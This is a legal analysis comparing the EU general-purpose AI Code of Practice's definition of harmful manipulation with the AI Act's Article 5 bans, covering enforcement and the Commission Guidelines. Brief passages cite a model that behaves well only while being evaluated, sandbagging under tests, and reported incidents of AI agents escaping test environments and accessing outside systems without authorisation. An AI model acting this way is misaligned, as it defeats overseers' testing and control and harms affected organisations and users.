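# Harmful manipulation in EU AI law: the general-purpose AI Code of Practice compared with Article 5 of the AI Act

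## The two texts and the law around them

European Union law deals with manipulation by artificial intelligence (AI) in two places. Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the EU's general law on AI, prohibits a short list of practices. The Safety and Security chapter of Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the companies building the most capable AI models. This chapter ("the Code" from here on) lists manipulation among the risks that those companies promise to assess and keep at an acceptable level, but it bans nothing. The Code uses "harmful manipulation" as the heading for this risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses the same phrase as a label for a ban in Article 5 that is itself worded differently.

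Article 5(1)(a) prohibits supplying or using an AI system that deploys subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". Article 5(1)(b) also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. In this report, "the Article 5 ban" means both prohibitions.

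The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model makes possible a "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The means are persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, and the targets are either large populations or people who take high-stakes decisions. The model's developer must assess that risk even if nobody has yet suffered harm or interacted with the model.

### Models and systems

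The two texts also apply to different things, the Code to general-purpose AI models and the Article 5 ban to AI systems. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many different products. An AI system is a working product or service, which may contain one or more such models along with an interface, instructions, filters and other components. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains GPT models. The Article 5 ban binds both the provider, meaning whoever develops the system and places it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, meaning whoever uses it under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

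The Code concerns only some AI models. In recital (b), the signatories (the companies that have signed it) accept that the chapter is relevant to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". They also accept that, when assessing a model, they should consider the system architecture and other software it may be built into, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. A developer studying manipulation risk therefore has to consider companion apps and campaign tools that other companies might build with the model. The developer's duty still concerns the model, and the other companies remain responsible for their own products under Article 5.

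### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk in three parts. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which means capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they damage, or can reasonably be expected to damage, fundamental rights, people's health and safety, public security or society in general. And it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the line of companies that build on a model and sell what they build. A fraudster who uses a small, old model to talk pensioners out of their savings may well cause significant harm, but that does not mean the model carries a systemic risk.

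Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model can be classed as posing systemic risk in two ways. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria such as the number of users. A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. In July 2025, CSET (2025), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, placed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet above the threshold, all of which are now old models. Training compute is a crude proxy for a model's ability to manipulate people, but it determines which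 developers owe the duties that follow.

### What Articles 55 and 56 require, and what a signature proves

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level; track and report serious incidents; and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The article does not mention manipulation by name. Article 56 provides for codes of practice that turn such general duties into procedures, and the Code of 10 July 2025 is the result.

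Before placing a model on the market, a signatory to the Code identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The company draws up its own list of risks the model might pose, but the list must include four "specified systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The company has far more discretion in deciding whether risks are acceptable. As CSET pointed out, signatories choose how much risk to accept, although they must set measurable risk tiers in advance and so cannot change the threshold just before a release.

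A company that follows the Code is not legally presumed to comply with the AI Act. CSET overstated the Code's effect when it wrote that the Code offers this "presumption of conformity". The Code's statement of objectives says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with Articles 53 and 55, and under Article 55(2) the presumption comes from complying with harmonised European standards, which are a different instrument. Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, confirms that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. For the same reason, the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, a binding measure that could have given the code general validity across the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and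 publishes the assessment.

A company that signs the Code may rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance, so it doesn't have to devise and defend its own method. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine. But the Code covers only the duties on models, so a company that follows every measure in it gains no defence if its chatbot breaches Article 5.

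A provider that declines to sign the Code is still bound by Article 55. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" and assess possible systemic risks. Whether it must assess harmful manipulation *as the Code defines it* is less clear, because only signatories have committed to the Code's list of four risks, and the statute contains only the general definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). In practice the room for disagreement looks small. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) lists harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, without distinguishing signatories from others. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, similarly reads the AI Office as expecting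 providers either to sign the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. The Commission's first list of signatories, published that August, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

### Dates and fines

The Article 5 ban has applied since 2 February 2025. According to KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), the chapter on penalties applied only from 2 August 2025, so the ban carried no fines for its first six months. The duties on general-purpose AI models began the same day, but fines for model providers were delayed for another year. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers and the Act's general arrangements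 for supervising AI systems both took effect on 2 August 2026, which is why EUbusiness also dates the start of enforcement for prohibited practices to that day.

Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the maximum fine for a prohibited practice as EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Article 99(3)), more than twice the EUR 15 million or 3% for a model provider's breach of its duties (Article 101(1)). In both cases the higher figure applies, except that small and medium-sized companies face the lower figure under Article 99. The Omnibus extended that relief to slightly larger "small mid-cap" firms, but only for lesser infringements, so a small mid-cap that manipulates people unlawfully can still be fined up to EUR 35 million.

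### Who enforces what after the 2026 amendments

Under the initial arrangement in 2024, national market surveillance authorities, which police product rules in each member state, would enforce Article 5. The AI Office, part of the Commission, would enforce the duties on models. The one overlap was that the AI Office also had supervisory powers over an AI system whose provider had built the underlying model.

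The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that overlap with exclusive supervision by the AI Office for many systems. The new Article 75(1) gives the Office this role for systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the model. It does the same for systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. The Office's competence covers all obligations under the AI Act, including Article 5.

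| Situation | Who enforces the Article 5 ban | Who enforces the duties on the model |
|---|---|---|
| A model developer offers its own chatbot | AI Office | AI Office |
| A start-up builds a companion app on another company's model | National authority | AI Office, against the model's developer |
| A very large online platform adds an AI assistant to its service | AI Office | AI Office |
| An unrelated retailer uses a model developer's chatbot on its customers | AI Office for the developer, national authority for the retailer | AI Office |
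| An EU institution uses an AI system | European Data Protection Supervisor | AI Office |

National authorities still supervise several kinds of system even where one company made both the model and the system: those related to products under EU product-safety law, those for critical infrastructure, certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide, and those for the administration of justice. Point 8 of the Act's Annex III covers both justice and democratic processes, including systems intended to influence elections, but the European Parliament and Council left only the justice systems to national authorities. The AI Office would therefore supervise a model developer's own tool for swaying voters.

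A national authority with good reason to suspect an infringement in an area the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. The Office can demand information, inspect premises, accept binding commitments and impose the Article 99 fines, with periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for companies that do not comply. For systems inside very large platforms, the legislature expects the first review to come through the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires.

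For the best-known chatbots, a single office now applies both definitions of harmful manipulation to the same company. The Omnibus does not merge the definitions, although this arrangement makes it more tempting to read them as one.

The Omnibus also extended Article 5. Since 2 December 2026, the article has banned AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview counts these two bans together as a ninth prohibited practice. "Manipulate" here means altering an image, not influencing a person. A provider can breach the new bans without intending such output if it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. This test is close to the logic of risk management.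 Parliament and Council did not rewrite the ban on manipulative techniques in the same way.

### The Guidelines and the Court

The Commission explains its reading of Article 5 in long guidelines with worked examples ("the Guidelines"), published in February 2025 and dated 29 July 2025 in their adopted form. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes them as non-binding and reserves authoritative interpretation for the Court of Justice of the European Union. A company can challenge an AI Office decision directly in the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company fined by a national authority goes to a national court, which can refer a question about the meaning of Article 5 to the Court of Justice.

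### Enforcement in 2026

No public report of 2026 enforcement has yet described an investigation, a fine or a request for information about manipulation under either text. The AI Office has so far pursued security. According to Mätzler, it sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers whose models carry systemic risk. Those questions could include manipulation, since Article 55 covers every systemic risk, but the published accounts do not mention it.

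The requests that made the news concerned AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) tied them to two episodes from the summer: an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers such incidents at all. In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

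The Commission has considerable powers in reserve. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or even recall a model, as a spokesman quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reminded providers in September. On manipulation, the closest thing to official activity is discussion. At the November meetings that Uuk describes, member states compared their experiences of the prohibited practices, and the Act's advisory forum discussed AI companions as a possible subject for its future work.

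## What Article 5 forbids

No decision on manipulation has been published, so the best evidence of what Article 5 forbids is its wording and the European Commission's interpretation of it. Each of the two bans is a single long sentence, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) take about thirty pages to explain them. The version of 4 February 2025 was a draft. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025) settled the content but left formal adoption until all the translations were ready. The Commission has promised regular reviews, but its web page for the Guidelines listed no revised version in April 2026. In the February text, paragraphs 58 to 97 cover Article 5(1)(a), and paragraphs 98 to 125 cover Article 5(1)(b) and the relation between the two.

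In paragraph 57, the Commission wants authorities to read Article 5's prohibitions narrowly because breaches interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. However, several of the Commission's own readings are not especially narrow.

The ban in Article 5(1)(a) has four conditions, and all four must hold at once:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
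2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to do so.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a commentary on the bans by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, counts this link as a fifth condition. The condition adds nothing to Article 5, which already contains the words "thereby causing" and "in a manner that causes", but it is useful to check separately. An authority could prove that a companion app lied to a user, that the user changed their behaviour and that the user came to harm, and still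 have no case if the harm had some other cause.

### Supplying or using a system

Placing a system on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Free products count too, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator. *Take-Aways (AI)*, a summary of the Guidelines on the Swiss data-law site datenrecht.ch, also includes access through an API, the interface through which other software calls a system. Putting into service covers both handing a system to somebody else for its first use and a company's first use of a system it built for itself. An insurer that builds a manipulative sales bot for its own website therefore can't escape the ban just because it never sold the bot.

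The AI Act doesn't define "use". The Commission interprets it as use at any time after the system has been placed on the market or put into service, and datenrecht.ch adds that this includes misuse, even if unforeseeable. A firm that turns an ordinary voice generator into a tool for fraud is therefore responsible for that use, regardless of the instructions. The maker of the voice generator isn't automatically liable, because providers and deployers each have their own responsibilities.

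Almost any commercial chatbot available in the EU will meet this condition, so disputes are likely to be about the other three.

### Three kinds of technique

The AI Act leaves all three kinds of technique undefined, and the definitions in use are the Commission's.

Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness. The European Commission mostly has in mind stimuli too brief or too faint to notice. Its plainest example is a system that flashes an image or line of text during a video, too fast for viewers to register but still capable of influencing them. EU media law already bans such techniques in audiovisual advertising. The Commission also considers how brain-computer interfaces might be used in future. It imagines a game, played with a headset that detects brain activity, in which AI covertly trains the player's brain to reveal things like bank details.

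The definition covers much more than hidden pictures, though. A technique can qualify if the person remains unaware of the influence, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions, values or opinions. Read literally, "how it works" would cover nearly every recommendation algorithm, since hardly anyone knows how those work. The Commission's examples even include misdirection, where a system draws attention to one thing so that the user misses another, although everything involved may be perceptible. If the category is this loose, keeping ordinary software out of the ban depends mostly on the conditions about distortion and harm.

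The Future of Privacy Forum finds the reference to values and opinions highly subjective and expects authorities to struggle with it. Its suggested example is the spread of an unlabelled deepfake on a matter of public interest. This seems to be the wrong category, because viewers see the deepfake but are mistaken about what it is, which makes it a case of deception.

A technique is purposefully manipulative if it is designed to, or objectively aims to, influence or control someone's behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy. Such techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's circumstances. The European Commission gives the example of a system that writes highly persuasive messages tailored to an individual's personal data. Recital 29 of the AI Act extends the ban to influence that people notice but cannot control or resist, so a companion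 app that sends its user pleas not to log off could be manipulative even if the user recognises the tactic. A technique can count as purposefully manipulative even if no human intended the manipulation, since a system can learn the technique in training.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, with the objective or the effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. The standard example is a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to pose as a friend or relative and run a scam. Ordinary hallucination, where a model makes something up by accident, will usually fall outside this category, but the Commission says the provider should have told users about the system's limitations and built in safeguards. It adds that nobody should have intended or deployed the system for sensitive settings such as health, education or elections. A visible label on AI-generated content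 lowers the risk of deception but does not rule out a breach, because a labelled deepfake can still distort behaviour.

One of the Commission's examples of deception is a system that learns to recognise when it is under evaluation, suspends its undesired behaviour, and resumes it once the evaluation is over. The Commission thinks that Article 5 may prohibit this if significant harm is reasonably likely. The example fits the article awkwardly because the person deceived is the tester. The tester's decision, such as approving a release, would have to lead to harm to users who were never deceived. Article 5 does cover harm to "another person", so the argument is available, although the link between deception and harm is much less direct than in the scam call.

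An authority doesn't have to classify a practice as a single type of technique, because techniques can overlap or be combined. The Commission expects combinations to be particularly effective, because manipulation can lead people to stop questioning the false information that follows.

### Material distortion

Using one of these techniques is prohibited only if it also materially distorts behaviour. Under Article 5(1)(a), this has two parts: the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and it thereby causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The European Commission interprets appreciable impairment as a substantial reduction in that ability, well beyond a minor influence and beyond lawful persuasion. The Commission also widens the second part to include behaving in a certain way, whereas the article refers only to taking a decision.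 The wider wording helps to cover compulsive use of an app, where it may be hard to identify a moment when the user made a decision.

The Commission says an informed decision requires knowledge of the available options, the risks and benefits of each, and the possible effects of the AI system on one's own behaviour. Few people know all of this when they make any decision, so the standard only makes sense as a comparison of how well a person could decide with and without the technique.

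Much of this comes from consumer law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits traders from misleading or pressuring consumers into transactions, and its Article 2(e) defines material distortion in nearly the same words as the AI Act, except that the decision must be "transactional". The European Commission calls the directive a possible "source of inspiration". It takes from the case law, in particular, that an authority need only prove that a practice was capable of changing behaviour, not that it did so, and that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision.

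The wording of the AI Act poses a problem for the first of these. The 2005 directive expressly covers practices that are "likely to" distort behaviour. In Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, "reasonably likely" applies to the harm, while the wording on the decision is "thereby causing them to take" it. A company could therefore argue that the ban applies only once somebody has actually taken a distorted decision. The Commission answers that effects need not have fully materialised if an objective assessment shows that they are likely, based on scientific knowledge and on how the system affects people in real life. This fits the AI Act's preventive purpose, and a ban on *placing a system on the market* would make little sense if it could only apply after the first victims. Still, the point is open until the Court of Justice rules on it.

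The directive also supplies a test, under which courts ask how a practice would affect the average consumer, someone reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. This is a legal judgement about a typical reaction and doesn't require a survey showing that a certain percentage of customers were misled. In *Compass Banca*, a November 2024 judgment that the European Commission cites, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's decisions. For Article 5(1)(a), the Commission asks authorities to consider the average individual within the group that the system targets.

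As an exception, the Commission allows authorities to examine a case from the perspective of specific individuals where using the average perspective proves difficult or ineffective. Authorities may then ask how far the system could undermine those individuals' autonomy and whether significant harm has occurred or is likely. The Commission gives two examples, very personalised manipulation and harmful effects on specific vulnerable groups. The wording of Article 5 supports this exception, since the ban covers distortion of the behaviour of "a person" and does not mention an average.

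This exception may well prove more important than the rule. The average-consumer test suits an advertisement that everybody sees. But a chatbot adapts each conversation to what the user has just told it, so there may be no common message to test against an average person. The argument for keeping the average test is that it gives companies some certainty, since a provider can design for typical users but can't know in advance what will unsettle one particular person. The Commission tries to address that concern elsewhere by asking what the provider could reasonably have foreseen.

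### Harm and what causes it

The last condition is significant harm, which may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The harm need not have happened yet, and it can fall on the person whose behaviour the system distorted, another person or a group.

The European Commission asks authorities to judge whether harm is reasonably likely by considering whether the provider or deployer could have foreseen it and whether they took appropriate steps to prevent it. The standard is objective, so a company's sincere belief that its product was harmless doesn't settle the matter. The system's opacity may also affect the conclusion about causation, although the Commission doesn't explain in which direction.

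Causes outside the system don't count if the company could neither control nor reasonably foresee them. The Commission's example is a user who becomes depressed because of events in their personal life that the provider doesn't know about. In practice, this exclusion will often be hard to apply because people tell chatbots about such events. Once a user has told a companion app about a bereavement, the provider will find it harder to claim it didn't know the user was vulnerable.

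### The well-being chatbot

Paragraph 84 gives an example of how the conditions apply together. A provider offers a chatbot meant to help users keep a healthy lifestyle through tailored advice on psychological and physical exercises. The chatbot instead exploits individual vulnerabilities and pushes people into unhealthy habits or dangerous activities, such as excessive sport without rest or water. Some users can be expected to follow the advice, and one might have a heart attack. The European Commission concludes that Article 5(1)(a) prohibits the system, even if the provider intended none of this.

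The condition on supply or use is easy to meet. The provider places the chatbot on the market when it first offers the chatbot commercially in the EU. If a gym chain gives its members access, the chain may also count as using it.

The technique is harder to identify, and the Commission does not name it. Purposeful manipulation is the most natural candidate. For example, the chatbot might notice that a user is ashamed of their weight and bring it up whenever they want to stop. Telling the user that water slows fat loss would look like deception. A single wrong answer about hydration would probably be neither. It would be closer to the accidental hallucinations that the Commission usually excuses, though that excuse is weaker for a product meant for health.

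The chatbot must also have distorted the user's behaviour. This means that it appreciably impaired the user's ability to judge the risk, and that the user kept exercising when they would otherwise have rested. The outcome could depend on whether distortion is assessed for the average user or for the individual. Most adults know that they should drink water during exercise, so a provider could reasonably argue that the average user would have ignored the advice. The Commission, however, refers to "certain users" who can be expected to follow it. It seems to take the individual perspective, which is defensible because the advice is personal and plays on each user's own weaknesses.

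A heart attack is clearly significant harm. An authority could act before anyone had one, for example if the provider's own testing or user complaints showed that people were following the chatbot's advice. The provider would be in a much better position if it had limited how much exercise the chatbot may recommend and made it stop when a user reports chest pain. A heart attack from an unrelated infection would not count, since the chatbot didn't cause it.

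The Commission overstates its conclusion at the end of the example, writing that the chatbot's capacity to distort certain users' behaviour in a significantly harmful way, together with the absence of preventive measures, "suffices for the prohibition to apply". Taken literally, this would remove the need for a manipulative technique and make any sufficiently careless health app illegal. That contradicts paragraph 61, where the Commission requires all four conditions to be met. The sentence is better read as meaning that the prohibition can apply without intention on the provider's part, assuming the chatbot already uses a manipulative technique.

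### Exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) shares Article 5(1)(a)'s requirements of supply or use, material distortion and significant harm. Instead of a technique, it requires exploitation of a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. An open and truthful offer can therefore still fall under the ban if it exploits, for example, an old man's failing memory. The Bundesnetzagentur's overview wrongly repeats the Article 5(1)(a) requirements for Article 5(1)(b), including the techniques.

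The other difference is that Article 5(1)(b) doesn't mention impairment of an informed decision. The European Commission explains that the people this provision protects already have a reduced capacity to make such decisions and can't defend themselves as other adults might. The omission also removes a possible defence. If an authority had to show that an AI toy impaired a six-year-old's informed decision to climb a bookcase, the manufacturer could reply that children that young don't make informed decisions about such things. Under Article 5(1)(b), it is enough that the toy substantially changed what the child did, and that this caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

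One of the Commission's examples is a toy that keeps children playing by setting them riskier and riskier challenges, including climbing furniture and handling sharp objects, in return for digital rewards. Vulnerability due to age covers everyone under 18 and older people, whose cognitive capacities may have declined even without dementia. Another example is a system that targets older people with personalised scams.

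Disability includes long-term physical, mental, intellectual and sensory impairments. The European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot for people with mental disabilities that exploits their limited capacities to sell them expensive medical products. An app that disabled people can't use is different because it doesn't exploit them. *AI therapy under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends the therapy example to young users. It also points out that a general-purpose chatbot can fall under the ban, just as a product marketed as therapy can, because Article 5 refers to a system's objective or effect and not to its intended purpose.

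The social or economic category is the least predictable. "Specific" here means that a person belongs to a vulnerable group or has a particular legal status, not that their situation is unique to them. Recital 29 mentions people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. The European Commission adds that temporary circumstances such as unemployment, over-indebtedness or migration status may qualify, but that loneliness does not, because anyone may be lonely. This exclusion matters for companion apps, because a lonely adult with none of the listed vulnerabilities can rely only on Article 5(1)(a), which requires identifying a technique and showing that it impaired an informed decision.

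Companies rarely have data that directly shows whether someone is desperate, so much depends on proxies. The Commission's example of exploitation is an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory loans at people who live in low-income postcodes and are in dire financial straits. Targeting people by phone model or by how often they travel generally doesn't count as exploitation, even though both are related to income. Accidental bias against poorer people doesn't automatically count either, but a provider will be treated as exploiting them if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and that significant harm is likely, and does nothing about it.

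When a practice seems to fall under both bans, the European Commission looks at its dominant aspect. Rapid image flashes that influence purchases fall under Article 5(1)(a) because they work on anyone. Insurance offers that exploit older people's reduced cognitive capacity fall under Article 5(1)(b). The maximum fine is the same under both, so the choice mostly affects what the authority has to prove.

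### How the wording changed

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 was much narrower than the article that became law.

| Element | Proposal of 2021 | Final text of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Relation to the distortion | "In order to" distort behaviour | Objective or effect |
| Whose behaviour, under (a) | A person's | A person's or a group's |
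| Test for distortion, under (a) | None beyond the word "materially" | Appreciable impairment of an informed decision, and a decision not otherwise taken |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant harm, including financial harm |
| Protected vulnerabilities | Age, physical or mental disability | Age, disability, specific social or economic situation |

When Commission officials presented the proposal, their example of subliminal manipulation was an inaudible sound in a lorry cab that pushes the driver to stay on the road longer than is safe. Their example for the other ban was a talking doll that leads a child into dangerous games, an early version of the toy example in the Guidelines. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted that bans in this form would prohibit much. They objected to the requirement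 of intent and the focus on harm to individuals. They pointed out that manipulation often causes harm cumulatively, without any single event serious enough to cross a legal threshold.

The Council, which represents the member states, had already proposed two of the later changes that the Future of Privacy Forum credits to the European Parliament: coverage of mere effects and of social or economic vulnerabilities. The Council's negotiating position of December 2022 included "the effect of" and "a specific social or economic situation", six months before Parliament voted on its own position. The Forum also credits Parliament with adding manipulative and deceptive techniques, harm to groups, and financial harm. Parliament did add the techniques, along with the informed-decision test. It also wanted to protect people from exploitation of their known or predicted personality traits, but this proposal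 was not adopted. If it had been, Article 5(1)(b) would have covered the profiling of ordinary adults, which now has to be addressed under Article 5(1)(a).

Parliament's version answered some of the early criticism but drew a new objection, that the added terms were undefined. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), Matija Franklin, Philip Moreira Tomei and Rebecca Gorman proposed definitions of all three techniques and argued that a decision should count as informed only if the person making it understands how the AI is influencing them. The legislature did not define the terms. The Commission's account of an informed decision includes a very similar condition, but only in non-binding guidance.

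The Future of Privacy Forum considers the threshold for both bans in the final text high and some of the elements highly subjective. The threshold does seem high, since an authority must prove every condition and the link between them. How subjective the elements are will depend partly on whether courts follow the Commission in borrowing from consumer law, where judges have applied the average-consumer test for decades.

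The legislature drafted the 2026 bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material more precisely than the ban on manipulation, putting the test of foreseeability and safeguards in the article itself. Under a separate rule, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), deployers fall under those bans only if they use the system for the purpose of producing such material. For manipulation, the equivalent guidance is still in the Guidelines. The legislature will have further chances to move it into the law, because Article 112(1) requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list of prohibited practices needs amending, according to a 2026 document in the Council of the EU's register.

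## The Code's definition, clause by clause

The Code's definition of harmful manipulation is far shorter than the Article 5 ban. Signatories use the definition to decide what to test before releasing a model, whereas authorities use Article 5 to decide whether somebody has broken the law. The company releasing the model is therefore the first to interpret the definition's vague words.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines harmful manipulation in three sentences, in point (4) of Appendix 1.4. The first sets out all the conditions, the second adds what the risk must at least include, and the third mentions possible consequences. The glossary explains only two of the definition's terms, "deception" and "including".

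| Words in the definition | Function | In the glossary? |
|---|---|---|
| "Enabling" | Condition | No |
| "Strategic distortion" | Condition | No |
| Human behaviour or beliefs | Condition; either is enough | No |
| Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Condition; either is enough | No |
| Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting | Condition; any one is enough | Deception only |
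| Significantly enhanced capabilities | Minimum content | Only the word "including" |
| Multi-turn interactions; influence that people miss | Emphasis | No |
| Democratic processes and fundamental rights | Possible consequence | No |
| Exploitation based on protected characteristics | Example of a consequence | No |

### The conditions in the first sentence

The definition covers risks "from enabling" manipulation, and the Code uses the same verb for weapons and cyber offence. Because "enabling" refers to what a model makes possible, a signatory has to consider manipulation that nobody has yet attempted. The definition does not specify whether the manipulator must be a person using the model or the model itself.

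Under the Code's definition, the model must enable a "strategic distortion". "Strategic" suggests a plan or a goal, which seems to exclude accidental errors. "Distortion" implies a comparison with what people would otherwise have thought or done. Article 5 uses the decision a person would otherwise have taken as its baseline, but the Code gives none, so the company has to choose its own. Counting every change of opinion after a conversation with the model would include people whom accurate information convinced, while counting only changes that rest on falsehoods would miss true but one-sided messages that play on a voter's fears.

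The distortion can affect behaviour "or beliefs", so a campaign that convinced half a country that its election officials were corrupt would qualify even if everyone still voted as they had planned.

The targets must be "large populations" or "high-stakes decision-makers". The Code sets no minimum size for a large population and does not list which offices count as decision-makers. Ministers, judges and central bankers are the obvious cases, but "high-stakes" describes the decision more than the person's rank, so an engineer who can shut down a power grid might count too. One such person is probably enough, because the phrase would add little to "large populations" if it required many. Manipulating one private individual is outside the definition unless it is part of manipulation on a much larger scale.

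The last condition is that the means must be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The wording is circular, since people are targeted through targeting, but "personalised" presumably refers to fitting a message to what the sender knows about the recipient. Unlike the second sentence, this one does not use "including" to make its list open-ended. That could matter for blackmail, such as when a model helps somebody find compromising material about a judge and draft a threat. A threat is hardly persuasion in the usual sense, and it need not deceive anyone. It would probably still qualify as personalised targeting, because it only works on that judge.

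Deception is the only one of the means that the Code defines. The glossary describes it as model behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others". A single invented fact is therefore not deception, but a model that regularly misleads people about the same subject could be deceptive even without anything resembling an intention. The definition also requires that people end up with false beliefs, so a lie that nobody believes would not meet it. Article 5, by contrast, covers techniques whose objective is to distort behaviour as well as those that have that effect.

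The drafters seem to have written the glossary entry on deception mainly for loss of control, where deception also appears. The entry's example, a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately under-performs, belongs under that risk. The entry fits political propaganda less well. If a campaigner has a model write false leaflets, the false beliefs come as much from the campaigner distributing the leaflets as from the model's behaviour. The signatory can still include the leaflets under harmful manipulation, because persuasion and personalised targeting are separate grounds for doing so.

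### What the second sentence adds

The second sentence begins "This includes". Under the Code's glossary, "including" and its grammatical variations introduce an open-ended set that readers must treat as the minimum, whereas in ordinary English they might introduce only an example. A signatory that left the second sentence out of its assessment would therefore not have covered the risk.

At a minimum, the definition covers "significantly enhancing capabilities" for persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. The equivalent sentences on weapons and cyber offence refer to lowering the barriers for malicious actors or increasing the impact achieved. The sentence on manipulation doesn't mention malicious actors, so a company can't limit its assessment to criminals and hostile states. A model could also enhance the capabilities of an advertising agency or a political party.

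The Code does not specify what "significantly" is measured against. A company might compare its model with a human campaigner working without AI, with other tools on the market or with its own previous model. Comparison with the previous model is the most lenient over time, because ten small improvements can each look insignificant but together make a model far more persuasive. Comparison with a person working without AI would capture the whole increase, but nearly every advanced model would then exceed the threshold, which makes this comparison less useful for deciding whether one more release is acceptable.

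The two sentences also join the three means differently, the first with "or" and the second with "and". Read very literally, the minimum concerns a model that enhances all three capabilities at once. This makes little difference because the minimum doesn't limit the first sentence, which still covers a model that only makes people more persuasive.

In the rest of the second sentence, the word "particularly" introduces two situations that the definition emphasizes but does not require: interactions over several turns, and influence that people are unaware of or "cannot reasonably detect". A model that writes a single, openly partisan message for each of a million voters can therefore fall under the definition. But a company that tested only single messages would miss the conversations the drafters singled out, in which the model learns about a person and adapts. The wording on detection resembles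 the Guidelines' account of subliminal techniques. Under Article 5, such unawareness can establish that a technique is of a prohibited kind, while under the Code it only marks the more worrying cases.

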